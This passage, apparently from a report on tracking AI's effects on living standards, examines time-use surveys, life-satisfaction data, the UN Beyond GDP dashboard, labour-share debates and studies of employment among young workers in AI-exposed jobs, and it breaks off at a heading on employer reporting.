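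Part of the drop came from the government shutdown, which also disrupted other statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown* explains that there are no diaries for 30 September to 11 November 2025. Diaries from the last 49 days of fieldwork represent the whole fourth quarter, so each counts nearly twice. Allowing for the missing days, the response rate would still have been only about 29 percent.

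Earlier studies found that non-response biased the results very little, but they date from years when far more people took part. One found that people with weak ties to their community were harder to reach. Workers who lose their jobs and withdraw from social life could be missing from the data for the same reason.

BLS released the 2025 results on 25 June 2026, when the oldest diaries were almost 18 months old. It publishes quarterly figures only once a year, with the annual results. The survey cost about $6 million in fiscal 2025, or nearly $1,000 per completed interview. Paying every respondent would raise the response rate, but BLS rejected that as too expensive. The BLS memo *Comments received in regulations.gov on the American Time Use Survey* (Woods and Denton, 2025) rules out a larger sample for budget reasons and says that the bureau has not scheduled an online version.

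The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) proposed new survey questions about AI in a Federal Register notice on 10 July and took comments until 8 September. The questions would cover whether people use AI, for which tasks, and how this relates to the time they spend on work, study, housework and leisure. Interviewers would ask them for two years from January 2027. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported that BLS was still seeking clearance from the White House budget office in July. The notices on the survey's home page don't mention an approval.

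On the normal schedule, the first answers would appear in mid-2028. They would be the first official American data to link AI use to a full day's activities, but the topics listed in the notice don't include whether people wanted the time that AI freed.

Britain publishes its results faster. Its Office for National Statistics moved to online diaries in 2020 and has since released results within months of short rounds of fieldwork. Online diaries are cheaper than phone interviews, but the samples are small and each round covers only a few days or weeks of the year. Most other European countries run large diary surveys about once a decade, and taking part is voluntary. A country could go through an entire AI transition between two rounds, although these diaries are more detailed than the American ones, with ten-minute slots and space for a second activity.

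### What the American sample could detect

A diary covers one day, so answers vary enormously. Someone with a steady 40-hour week reports 8 hours of work on a Tuesday and none on a Sunday. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the standard deviation is equivalent to 3.9 hours a day for leisure and 4.3 for work. The smallest change between two years that a survey would detect four times in five, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly

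2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 × 1.5 ÷ n)

where n is the number of interviews each year. The 1.5 is an assumed allowance for the precision lost through weighting. With samples the size of 2025's, the formula gives:

| Group | Interviews a year | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, leisure | 6,100 | 14 minutes a day |
| Employed people, paid work | about 3,700 | 21 minutes a day |
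| Gap in paid work between the more and less AI-exposed halves of employed people | about 1,850 in each half | 42 minutes a day |
| Any group of 200 people, leisure | 200 | 80 minutes a day |

The Korean time saving of 1.4 percent would be about 4 minutes a day for the average employed American, far too little to detect. Jiang and colleagues found that working hours rose by the equivalent of 32 minutes a day after ChatGPT's release. A simple comparison of the two halves would miss an effect of that size about four times in ten.

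The time-use survey could also miss mass layoffs. Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis found in *Time Use During the Great Recession* (2013) that about half of lost working hours became leisure and about 30 percent became housework and similar unpaid work. If one adult in fifty (more than five million people) lost a full-time job, average leisure would rise by only about 3 minutes a day. About one adult in twelve would have to lose a job before the survey could reliably detect the change in a single year.

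Comparing the latest year with the average of the previous five would lower the threshold for leisure from 14 minutes to 11. Lowering it to 5 minutes would take about 51,000 interviews a year. The survey is therefore poorly suited to giving the first warning of a problem, but it can help explain what people do with their time once employment or pay figures have revealed one.

### Free time or lost work?

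An extra hour of television looks the same in a diary whether the viewer finished work early or had a shift cancelled. Splitting the results by employment status helps, and BLS already collects the data to do this. BLS can also link each diary to the person's earlier answers in the monthly household survey, which would show whether someone now at home had a job the year before, and in which occupation.

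Employment status can't separate everyone, though. A clerk on reduced shifts is still employed, and a programmer who has given up looking for work isn't officially unemployed. A few added questions would separate them from people who chose their free time:

| Question | Finished early on full pay | Shifts cut | Laid off, stopped looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you like more paid hours at your usual rate? | No | Yes | Probably yes |
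| Who decided that you would work less than a year ago? | Worker | Employer | Employer |
| How has your pay changed since then? | Same | Lower | Gone |
| What was your strongest feeling during that hour? | Probably positive | Either | Either |

The question about who decided is the most useful of these. People adapt, and a programmer who has been out of work for two years may say he no longer wants a job, but he will probably remember being laid off. The question about feelings is the least reliable guide to whether the time was chosen, given what Knabe and colleagues found about the moods of the unemployed. It is still worth asking because it could show that jobs had become more stressful for people who kept them.

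Interviewers could ask whether AI had done any of yesterday's tasks and what the person did with the time saved. Many people won't know whether AI caused a cut in their hours, so the answers would be better evidence about time saved than about work lost.

There is a precedent for adding such questions. *Expanded Time Use Survey Planned* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) reports that in 2011 BLS proposed asking diary respondents about their life satisfaction and their emotions the day before, much as it had in 2010, with the National Institute on Aging as sponsor. Woods and Denton confirm that BLS has no money of its own for extra questions, so a sponsor would have to pay this time too.

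The questions about how many hours people want to work and who decided their hours would be more useful in the monthly household survey, which reaches about 42,500 households. The diary survey could then focus on how people spent their time and how they felt.

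## The case for life-satisfaction surveys and official dashboards

Time diaries cover only activities, and Jones and Klenow's formula covers only consumption, leisure, inequality and length of life, so either could miss a harm from AI that nobody anticipated. If statisticians ask people to rate their lives as a whole, they don't have to decide in advance which parts of life to measure. The answers should reflect whatever matters to each respondent, including the fear of losing a job or the loss of status after losing one.

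Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of their life, and surveys commonly measure it with one of two questions. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, an international academic project, ask "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" for an answer from 1 to 10. The polling company Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder, with the worst possible life for them at step 0 and the best at step 10, and to say which step they are on. Both questions measure a judgement, unlike the U-index, which adds up feelings over a day.

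### How much the answers can show

Mood affects a person's answer, but in a large sample these effects mostly cancel out. Sampling error is a bigger problem. In *Growth and Happiness in China, 1990-2015*, Easterlin, Wang and Wang give a margin of error of 0.13 points for a sample of about 1,000 people, which implies that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2. With the same allowance for weighting as in the time-use calculation, a survey of 1,000 people a year can reliably detect a change of about 0.3 points between two years.

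A life-satisfaction survey with a small sample could miss widespread layoffs. If one adult in twenty lost a job and rated their life one point lower, the national average would fall by 0.05 points, and detecting that drop would take about 38,000 interviews a year. The average would probably fall further, because layoffs also worry people who still have jobs.

Adaptation is a harder problem, because people can get used to worse conditions and return to their old ratings. Unemployment seems to lower life satisfaction for longer than most theories of adaptation suggest. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* uses annual surveys of 355 East Germans who were 23 in 1996. In all 16 rounds, those who had never been unemployed were more satisfied than those who had been unemployed once, and those with repeated spells were the least satisfied. The gap remained in 2016, when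 only 2 percent were out of work. Some of the gap may have existed before anyone lost a job, since less satisfied people may be more likely to become unemployed.

Suppose a different 2 percent of adults lose their jobs to AI every year, and each of them then rates life one point lower. If the effect lasts, the national average is 0.2 points lower after ten years. If the effect halves in the second year and disappears in the third, the average never falls by more than 0.03, even as the total number of people who have lost their jobs keeps growing. A slow loss of influence, like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, might be even harder to detect because there would be no sudden shock for people to react to.

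### Egypt and Tunisia before 2011

The best-known success for these surveys came just before the Arab Spring. Gallup classifies people as "thriving" if they rate both their present life and the life they expect in five years highly enough. Clifton and Morales report in *Egyptians', Tunisians' Well-Being Plummets Despite GDP Gains* that the thriving share of Egyptians fell by 17 percentage points between 2005 and 2010, to 12 percent. In Tunisia it fell by 10 points between 2008 and 2010. GDP per head rose by about a third in both countries between 2005 and 2010, according to USSEE's *Growth of GDP and Discontent in Egypt and Tunisia*, although its figures probably include some inflation.

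Statistics on income distribution gave little warning either. The World Bank paper *Unhappy Development* (Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues, 2015) notes that income inequality didn't worsen in most of the region, and that in many of its developing countries the poorest 40 percent gained faster than average. Yet Egypt's average rating on the ladder fell from 5.5 in 2007 to 4.4 in 2010.

HuffPost's *Egyptian, Tunisian Well-Being Dropped As GDP Rose* reports that the biggest drop came between 2007 and 2008, when the share of Egyptians who were thriving fell from 25 to 13 percent. Gallup interviewed only about 1,000 people a year at the time, but sampling error would account for a difference of roughly 4 points at most, so it can't explain a 12-point fall.

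The cause is much less certain. Arampatzi and colleagues found that people in the region rated their lives lower if they were dissatisfied with their standard of living, the job market or corruption. This is weak evidence of cause, because gloomy respondents may give low marks to everything. They also mention rising food prices, which standard inflation and poverty measures cover poorly, and disappointment among educated young people who could no longer count on a government job. A better price index might have shown the rise in food prices, but hardly any economic statistic would have shown the disappointment.

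Survey questions about the economy could also mislead. Gallup found that Tunisians' opinions of the national economy improved sharply between 2009 and 2010, while their ratings of their own lives fell.

A World Bank blog post argues that life evaluations gave a clear warning in Tunisia, Egypt, Yemen and Bahrain while GDP showed little sign of trouble. But these examples were chosen with hindsight. Clifton and Morales report that wellbeing in Morocco in 2010 was similar to Egypt's, yet Morocco's monarchy survived. A fair test of whether the surveys predict unrest would count every country where ratings dropped sharply, including those where no unrest followed. A government watching for harm doesn't need the surveys to predict revolutions, though, because a fall in ratings is itself a reason to investigate.

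### China after 1990

China is a closer parallel to a harmful AI transition, because its output soared while employers shed workers on a huge scale. Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues (2012), in *China’s life satisfaction, 1990–2010*, report that GDP per head grew at least fourfold between 1990 and 2009. From comparisons between rich and poor countries, they would have expected life satisfaction to rise by 0.6 to 1 point. The World Values Survey shows a fall instead:

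| Year | Average life satisfaction in China (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 7.29 |
| 2001 | 6.53 |
| 2007 | 6.76 |
| 2012 | 6.85 |

The decline in satisfaction was concentrated among the poor. According to IndustryWeek's *Economic Growth Sows Unhappiness in China*, the share of people reporting high satisfaction fell from 65 to 42 percent in the lowest income group between 1990 and 2010, but rose from 68 to 71 percent in the highest.

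Easterlin and colleagues blame unemployment and the collapse of the safety net. Between the early 1990s and 2004, state-owned firms cut 50 million of their 78 million jobs. Workers had relied on those jobs for housing, health care and pensions as well as pay. Output kept growing because the government moved money and staff from many small, labour-intensive firms to a few large, productive ones. Average real wages also rose markedly, so a government watching only GDP and average pay would have missed the harm to these workers.

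People who kept their jobs also seem to have worried. In 2002, when unemployment was at or near its peak, 48 percent of Chinese respondents in another survey said the economy was bad. In 2014 only 6 percent did, although GDP was growing more slowly.

One reason for doubt is the starting rating of 7.29, which is very high for a country as poor as China was in 1990 and comes from a single survey of about 1,000 people. Easterlin and colleagues defend it by pointing out that every income, education and occupation group averaged above 7, and that ratings in Soviet Russia were almost identical. But people under communist governments may have given interviewers the answer that seemed safe, which would also explain both facts.

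The evidence for a dip is good even without the 1990 figure. Every series that began before 2000 showed higher satisfaction before 2000 than in 2000–2005. The series from the Chinese firm Horizon is less reliable than it looks, because Horizon added a middle answer, "average", in 2000 and permanently from 2002, and that change alone could have lowered the score. But a Gallup series that offered the same four answers throughout also shows the dip. The claim that people were less satisfied in 2012 than at the start does depend heavily on the 1990 survey.

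The explanation has even less data behind it. Easterlin and colleagues compared life satisfaction with unemployment, safety-net coverage and several rival causes, but they had only five survey years. Unemployment and the safety net fitted best, and they came close to significance at the 10 percent level but did not reach it. The history of mass layoffs still makes their account plausible, and it suggests that reliable unemployment figures, which China lacked, would have given much of the same warning.

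### False alarms and missed harms

Life satisfaction can fall during growth that eventually benefits most people. Arampatzi and colleagues cite several studies finding that, among countries with similar incomes, people in faster-growing economies are less happy on average. Rapid change is unsettling, and it can raise expectations faster than incomes. On the ladder question, someone who hears about new AI fortunes might imagine a better "best possible life" and rate their own life a step lower, even though nothing in it has changed.

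A survey's starting year can create a false alarm or hide a real decline. Earlier researchers found Chinese life satisfaction to be falling, flat or rising, largely because their data covered different parts of the same U-shaped curve. A government that began its survey in 2002 would have missed the decline and recorded only improvement.

Gallup surveys more than 140 countries a year, so at the usual 5 percent significance level, three or four would show a statistically significant fall each year by chance, even if life satisfaction had not changed in any country.

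A rising life-satisfaction score doesn't rule out harm either. In China, life satisfaction recovered after 2005 while coal use and income inequality kept growing. Easterlin and colleagues cite a study in which pollution affected people's daily moods but not their overall life satisfaction. Once people take such conditions for granted, they may stop rating their lives lower because of them.

### The United Nations dashboard

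A dashboard publishes several indicators side by side without combining them. *Counting What Counts*, published in May 2026 by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which the UN Secretary-General appointed, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators for every country. The indicators range from deaths in conflict to clean drinking water, and nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015.

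The group warns that AI could bring much faster productivity growth and mass unemployment at the same time, and calls it "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone. It expects AI to affect every area the dashboard covers. None of the 31 indicators measures AI, but seven bear directly on whether people are losing out:

| Indicator | Harm from AI it could show | Data available now |
|---|---|---|
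| Household disposable income per head | Lower average living standards | About 70–80 countries |
| Labour underutilisation | Layoffs, cut hours and people giving up the search for work | Yearly in 66% of countries |
| Time spent on unpaid housework and care | Paid work replaced by unpaid work | 46% of countries, about every five years |
| Life satisfaction | Harms that nobody listed | Yearly in over 140 countries, from Gallup |
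| Loneliness | Isolation after losing work | Yearly in over 140 countries, from Gallup |
| Gini index | Income going to fewer households | 87% of countries, about every three years |
| Wealth share of the richest 1% | Gains on AI shares | Most countries, but often from models |

Labour underutilisation is probably the most useful of these for an early warning, because it includes many people whom the ordinary unemployment rate misses.

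The dashboard omits the labour share, although it is an official indicator for the Sustainable Development Goals. The group gives no reason. It says it chose only outcomes and left out the conditions that produce them, so it may have seen the labour share as a cause of living standards. But the dashboard does include the country's stock of buildings and machines, which is no more an outcome than the labour share is.

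Leaving out labour's share of income creates a gap, because shareholders' gains can keep average disposable income rising while that share falls. The Gini index and the top wealth share might eventually show the shift, but they are among the dashboard's slower or less reliable indicators. Nothing on the dashboard measures workers' bargaining power.

The group asked governments to set up national versions by 2027, but so far governments have mostly held consultations. The United Nations' *Beyond GDP intergovernmental process resumes* (2026) reports that more than 160 governments, organisations and other contributors commented over the summer, and that member states received a paper summarising the options in September. Talks led by Spain and Malaysia resumed on 10 November, with the goal of a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics. Britain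 already tracks 59 wellbeing indicators of its own.

Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari, who have worked on such measures with developing countries, think compiling the figures is easier than getting finance ministries to use them. The British, Dutch and Italian governments have gone further than most by building wellbeing measures into budgeting or reports to parliament.

### One number or many

If disposable income rises while life satisfaction falls, a dashboard shows the conflict but not whether people are better off overall. United Nations University argues that a headline index is essential because scattered indicators often become secondary priorities and fail to influence decisions. Bizikova sees simplicity as one of GDP's main strengths and warns that few people may use a crowded dashboard.

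The expert group discussed a headline number at length but couldn't agree on one. Its report describes two possibilities. The simpler one adjusts household disposable income for inequality, much like a corrected version of Kandasamy's index. It would need only existing data and would start from household income rather than GDP. The broader one would also lower a country's score if, for example, its health or environment fell short of a benchmark such as the median country. That could make it a poor warning system for rich countries, because if the index only penalised shortfalls, health could decline for years in a country well above the median without lowering its score.

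Dashboards have the opposite weakness, because a government can choose to highlight the indicators that make it look good. If each of the 31 indicators were as likely to improve as to get worse, a minister would have about 15 improvements to announce in a typical year. Combining the indicators into a single index makes this harder, but whoever designs the index can choose weights that flatter the government. UN members still disagree about whether to have no headline number, a few, or a single index.

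Life-satisfaction surveys partly avoid the problem of choosing weights, since respondents do the weighting themselves. But life satisfaction is a less stable measure than equivalent income, because a person's rating can change with their expectations even when they would not trade their new situation for the old one. A more practical compromise would be for a statistical office to choose a few indicators in advance and publish them all beside GDP every time, so that the public would see the others even if a minister cited only the best one. For AI, the indicators could be disposable income for the poorer half, labour underutilisation, the labour share and life satisfaction.

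### Speed and cost

The expert group wants figures at least once a year, but several of its indicators are published two to four years late. In early 2026, the latest figures for healthy life expectancy were from 2021. Most rich countries could publish the employment and income indicators much sooner, using statistics they already compile.

Life satisfaction would be cheap to speed up. The World Values Survey reached China only about every five or six years, and Gallup's annual poll is private, with samples too small for subtle changes. A government could instead add the ladder question to a large survey that it already pays for. The question takes well under a minute, compared with 20 minutes for a time diary. (Moving to an online panel could save more money, but AI-written answers are a growing risk there.)

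If the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asked the life-satisfaction question once a quarter to one adult in each of the 42,500 households in the monthly survey, it could detect a change of about 0.05 points between two quarters. It could also compare people in jobs with high and low AI exposure, but the smallest detectable gap between the groups would be at least about 0.1 points.

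## Can the figures show that AI is the cause?

A fall in the labour share or in life satisfaction is evidence that people are losing out, but not that AI is the reason. Some economists think a government doesn't need to know the reason to respond. A family that has lost a wage needs money whether the job went because of software, imports or a recession, and unemployment insurance already pays whatever the cause. In his blog post *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Jared Bernstein, who advised President Biden on economics, takes roughly this position. He blames a mixture of weak bargaining power, tax law and financial markets, and wants direct steps to share the gains whatever the exact mixture is.

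The opposing view is that the remedy depends on the cause. If high interest rates have stopped firms from hiring, the central bank can cut rates. If AI is doing the work instead, a cut could make the problem worse by making data centres cheaper to finance. In a November speech, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve listed three explanations for labour's falling share of income, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026): technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power. A tax on AI computing would address only the first.

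Both sides are right, but about different policies. Governments don't have to know whether AI is the cause before they offer income support, but they should know before they tax AI or set up a programme to retrain people out of exposed jobs.

### The record low of 2026

The labour share reached a record low in 2026, while companies were spending heavily on AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the timing is mostly a coincidence. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he attributes the productivity gains behind the fall to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and companies hiring less after taking on too many people around the pandemic. He thinks AI has so far only added to the concentration of profits in a few firms.

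The timing supports him, because most of the fall in the labour share since 2000 came before ChatGPT existed. The share has fallen by about 11 points over that period, but in June New York Fed economists put it only 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level.

Inflation is another candidate. Bernstein gives a formula that holds approximately for small changes:

percentage change in the labour share = growth in hourly pay − inflation − growth in output per hour

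In the second quarter of 2026, output grew by 1.7 percent on 0.3 percent more hours, so output per hour grew by about 1.4 percent. Pay rose by 2.6 percent, but Daco calculates that it was flat or slightly down after a spring and summer of oil-driven inflation. With real pay flat, the formula gives a 1.4 percent fall in the labour share, or about 0.7 points. Had pay kept up with both prices and productivity, the share wouldn't have moved. (Inflation here means producers' prices, so dearer Texan oil counts and dearer imported oil doesn't.)

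The formula can't show whether AI is the cause, though. AI could raise output per hour or hold down pay, but so could a new warehouse conveyor or a weaker union.

Part of the fall reflects how business owners report their income rather than a loss for workers. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, whose estimate Bernstein cites, attribute about a third of the decline since 2000 to changes in tax law that led owners to report as profit what had been pay. But Barr finds that a downward trend remains after such adjustments.

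The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) compared the fall in the labor share since the pandemic with earlier business cycles. It resembled the cycles before 2000, when the share jumped in a recession and then slipped back during the recovery. Practically all of the change between 2019 and 2024 happened inside industries rather than through shifts of output between them, as in the previous two recessions.

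That is weaker evidence against AI than it looks, because AI would also have effects within industries, by letting an insurer or a law firm produce the same output with fewer people. The split also ends in 2024, and Barr described the fall over the past year as particularly steep.

A second New York Fed post leaves even less of the fall in the labour share to attribute to AI. Liberty Street Economics' *The R*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026), written by the bank's president, John Williams, and Sophia Cho, compares the labour share with the natural rate of interest, the real rate at which the economy runs at its normal level with stable inflation. Since 1970, each one-point fall in the natural rate has been associated with a fall of about 2.5 points in the labour share. The natural rate was between 2.5 and 4 percent until 2000 and is now about 1 percent, which would account for a fall of roughly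 4 to 7 points in the labour share. A forecast based on the natural rate alone follows the actual labour share closely until the end of 2025, and allowing for other influences hardly improves it.

Cho and Williams think slower growth and longer lives may have lowered both interest rates and workers' share. They don't claim that low rates cut workers' share. The natural rate of interest is also an estimate, since nobody can observe it.

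S&P Global (2026) reports that economists most often blame globalisation and the market power of very large companies, but that the causes are uncertain and there are probably several. On present evidence, AI could account for some of the fall since 2024, but not much of the fall since 2000.

### Has a series left its old path?

One way to look for AI's effects in national statistics is to check whether the figures differ from what past data would predict. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* (2026) does this each month for 12 American indicators. It looks for signs of explosive growth, in which machines replace labour so well that output no longer depends on the number of workers.

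The lab first fits a straight line to each indicator, usually from 1997 to 2019:

indicator = a + b × time + deviation

The deviation in one period partly carries over into the next, as in real economic data, where a bad quarter tends to follow another. For shares, the lab uses log(s/(1 − s)) instead of the share s, because a straight line would eventually pass 100 percent.

It then uses the fitted line and deviations to generate many artificial histories, and fits the line again to each of them to allow for the original line being slightly wrong. From each artificial history it simulates values after 2019, which together give the range that chance alone would produce. It then compares the latest one-year average with that range. A value in the top 5 percent is strong evidence of transformation, one in the next 15 percent is mild evidence, one in the bottom 20 percent is contradictory evidence,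 and any other value is neutral.

| Grade, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing's share of equipment; software's share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |
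| Contradictory | None |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports "no decisive evidence of transformation". Four indicators are now mild, up from three in May, when the lab called the project the Takeoff Tracker.

The strong grade for capital's share depends on the lab's unusual choice to centre its simulated values on the trend line's 2010 value instead of extending the old trend beyond that year. The grade sounds alarming because a rising capital share means a falling labour share.

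Suppose the trend line puts capital's share at 40 percent in 2010, rising by 0.3 points a year, and 95 percent of the simulated values are below 43. If the share keeps rising at that pace, it reaches 44.8 percent in 2026 and the grade is strong, even though the trend has not changed since the 1990s. If the lab had extended the trend, the simulated values would centre on 44.8 and the grade would be neutral.

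The lab chose this deliberately because it wants to count the persistence of an old trend as evidence. That makes sense for measuring how close the economy is to running without workers, but it doesn't help a government that wants to know whether AI is responsible. The lab's own note on capital's share describes a continuing historical upward trend. Publishing both versions would be easy, and a strong grade on both would suggest a real break from the trend. However, extending the trend could hide AI's effect if AI is sustaining a rise that would otherwise have levelled off.

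Chance also produces some alarms. If nothing had changed, each of the 12 indicators would have a one in five chance of a mild or strong grade, so two or three would get one on average. Six actually got one, but at least two of those reflect old trends, and several indicators tend to move together.

The neutral grades are more informative. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast, and it isn't. This doesn't rule out AI as the cause, because GDP may miss some of AI's output, but it fits Daco's account better than it fits mass automation.

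Interest rates could eventually provide a clearer test. The lab expects an AI takeoff to raise real interest rates while labour's share falls, but in Cho and Williams's data the two have fallen together. If the natural rate rose for several years while the labour share kept falling, the past relationship couldn't explain it, and AI would be a much more likely cause.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

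National totals combine people AI could replace with people it barely affects. The other main method compares these two groups. If AI is the cause, jobs with high AI exposure should do worse than other jobs, and the gap should open after the technology arrives.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the best-known study of this kind, uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure and follows employment in each group by age. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs fell 16 percent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same jobs were unaffected.

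A bank might be hiring fewer young people simply because business is bad. To allow for this, the study splits employment in each firm into three parts:

log(employment) = the firm's usual number in that group + the firm's overall change that month + the gap for that exposure group

A general hiring freeze changes the second part, but the third part changes only if the bank's AI-exposed jobs shrink relative to its other jobs. Even that change could have a cause other than AI. High interest rates, for example, might lead the bank to cancel software projects while keeping its security guards.

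Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that the gap had grown to 19 percent by June, from 15 percent a year earlier on the same measure. Since November 2022, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10 percent in the other three, a fall of about 19 percent relative to those three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the three less exposed groups.

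Comparing employment in jobs exposed to AI with employment in other jobs can exaggerate the harm. If each group would have had 100 young workers, but 10 who would have become programmers become care workers instead, the totals are 90 and 110. Employment in the exposed group is then 18 percent lower, although everybody has a job. The real figures are close to that pattern. This doesn't prove that young people moved into other jobs, but such a shift would explain how exposed jobs could shrink without much extra unemployment. The would-be programmers might still earn less.

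Several findings point to AI. The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked. It remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or control for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where, according to records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, people mostly hand whole tasks to AI instead of working with it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues still describe their results as patterns, not causal estimates. Accounting for education shrinks the gap, and some of it began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys, and the estimates with firm-level controls have become more sensitive to technical choices. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, the decline under the fullest set of controls becomes statistically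 significant only in 2024, and earlier declines probably had other causes.

The differences are small when workers of all ages are counted together. From November 2022 to the spring of 2026, employment grew by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports growth of 0.1 percent and 1.1 percent, respectively, in the year to July 2026. Workers aged 22 to 25 were only 7.4 percent of the sample in 2022. If about two-thirds of them were in the more exposed groups, as in the whole sample, a 19 percent shortfall among those young workers would be less than 1 percent of all employment, and an ordinary employment report would hardly show it.

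The dashboard follows 25,000 firms that stayed with ADP for five years, so it leaves out start-ups, which might be hiring the young programmers that older firms no longer want. But the researchers found a similar gap when they included firms that enter or leave the data.

### Studies that find little effect

Critics offered other explanations as soon as the payroll study appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, while others blamed overhiring in technology or distortions from remote work. Brynjolfsson replied that "whatever it is", the effect isn't going away.

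The Danish evidence is the most serious challenge because it separates exposure to AI from use of it. Humlum and Vestergaard studied about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and found no overall change in hours or earnings. The first version of their paper, in 2025, ruled out average effects of more than 1 percent. They also found the American pattern, in which young workers in exposed jobs fall behind. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

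If AI were the cause, the firms that promoted it should have cut back more than other firms. Something else was probably hurting young Danes in those occupations, unless non-adopters were losing business to firms that used AI or their own staff were using chatbots anyway. In an American study, however, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used résumés and job postings to show that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't.

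In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested for an effect on unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They compared the change in unemployment among recent graduates with the change among older graduates and, separately, among young people without degrees. For example, if unemployment rose from 8 to 9 percent among recent graduates and from 2.5 to 3 percent among older ones, they would attribute half a percentage point of the increase to something that affected recent graduates in particular.

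Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent graduates. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly 2 percentage points to the graduates' rate, but that broader rate hadn't risen significantly either. The government survey they used reaches few recent graduates, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also found some link between unemployment in 2026 and how easily an occupation's work can be done remotely. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler similarly found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring in AI-exposed jobs.

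Researchers also disagree about what kind of harm to look for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer jobs but no change in base pay. Azar and colleagues found lower pay but no loss of jobs, as did *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent after 2023 in those where people use Claude most. The effect was largest for low-paid service workers, at 24.3 percent, and absent for top earners, which is an odd pattern for a technology that mainly does office work. Low-paid workers had won unusually large raises just after the pandemic, so part of the slowdown may be the end of that boom.

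The studies use different data, age groups and definitions of exposure, so both kinds of harm could exist, but a government can't yet treat either as established. The case for an effect on young workers' hiring is stronger, because it has grown for over a year and American administrative records show a broadly similar pattern.

### Hiring that never happens

Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, of whom 30 leave or are promoted each year. It normally hires 30 replacements. After introducing AI it hires only 10, and a year later it has 80 analysts. The 20 lost jobs don't appear in layoff counts because the firm laid nobody off.

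Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap for young workers has opened mainly through less hiring, not more departures. The 20 people who weren't hired don't know that they would have been. Some will be in other jobs or back at university. Those looking for work count as unemployed, but if they have never had a job, the household survey records no previous occupation, so statisticians can't tell whether AI was doing the work they trained for. Most also haven't worked long enough to claim unemployment benefits.

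The monthly survey that measures the quit rate also counts hires, but it reports both only by industry. Payroll records that give age and occupation are the best way to detect a shortfall of analysts.

*AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our Metrics Have Not Caught Up* (Chopra, 2026) argues that even hiring figures come late, because AI changes the work inside a job long before the number of jobs changes. Chopra compared American states and found that unemployment, income per head and GDP explained only about 5 percent of the variation in an index of how many skills AI could perform. He calls this a measurement failure, but it may just mean that exposure to AI hasn't yet harmed many people, in which case unemployment figures shouldn't reflect it. The index is useful for deciding where to look for harm, but it can't show whether any has occurred.

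### Asking who uses AI

Surveys of AI use should be a better guide to what AI has done than exposure scores, which measure what it could do. Governments have started to run such surveys. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, about 55 percent of American workers in March 2026 had used AI at work for at least one of 11 tasks. Of those users, 24 percent had used it every day in the past week, 46 percent on at least one day but not every day, and 30 percent not at all. Fewer than 40 percent of all workers had therefore used it that week.

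The bureau also asked the past week's users how much longer their work would have taken without AI:

| Time saved in the week | Share of users |
|---|---|
| More than 4 hours | 15% |
| 3 to 4 hours | 15% |
| 1 to 2 hours | 31% |
| Less than 1 hour | 25% |
| None | 10% |
| AI added time | 3% |

The survey runs every two months, which is fast for official statistics. But it asks workers about their use of AI on the job, so it misses people who have already lost their jobs to AI. Its definition of AI includes voice recognition, and some people won't know whether the software they use contains AI.

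Surveys of firms have a similar weakness. The Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, but it counts a café that writes its menus with a chatbot the same as an insurer that has automated its claims department. Neither survey can show on its own whether people lose work after a firm adopts AI. Statisticians would have to track employment at the same firms over time, as Humlum and Vestergaard did.

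### Making employers report

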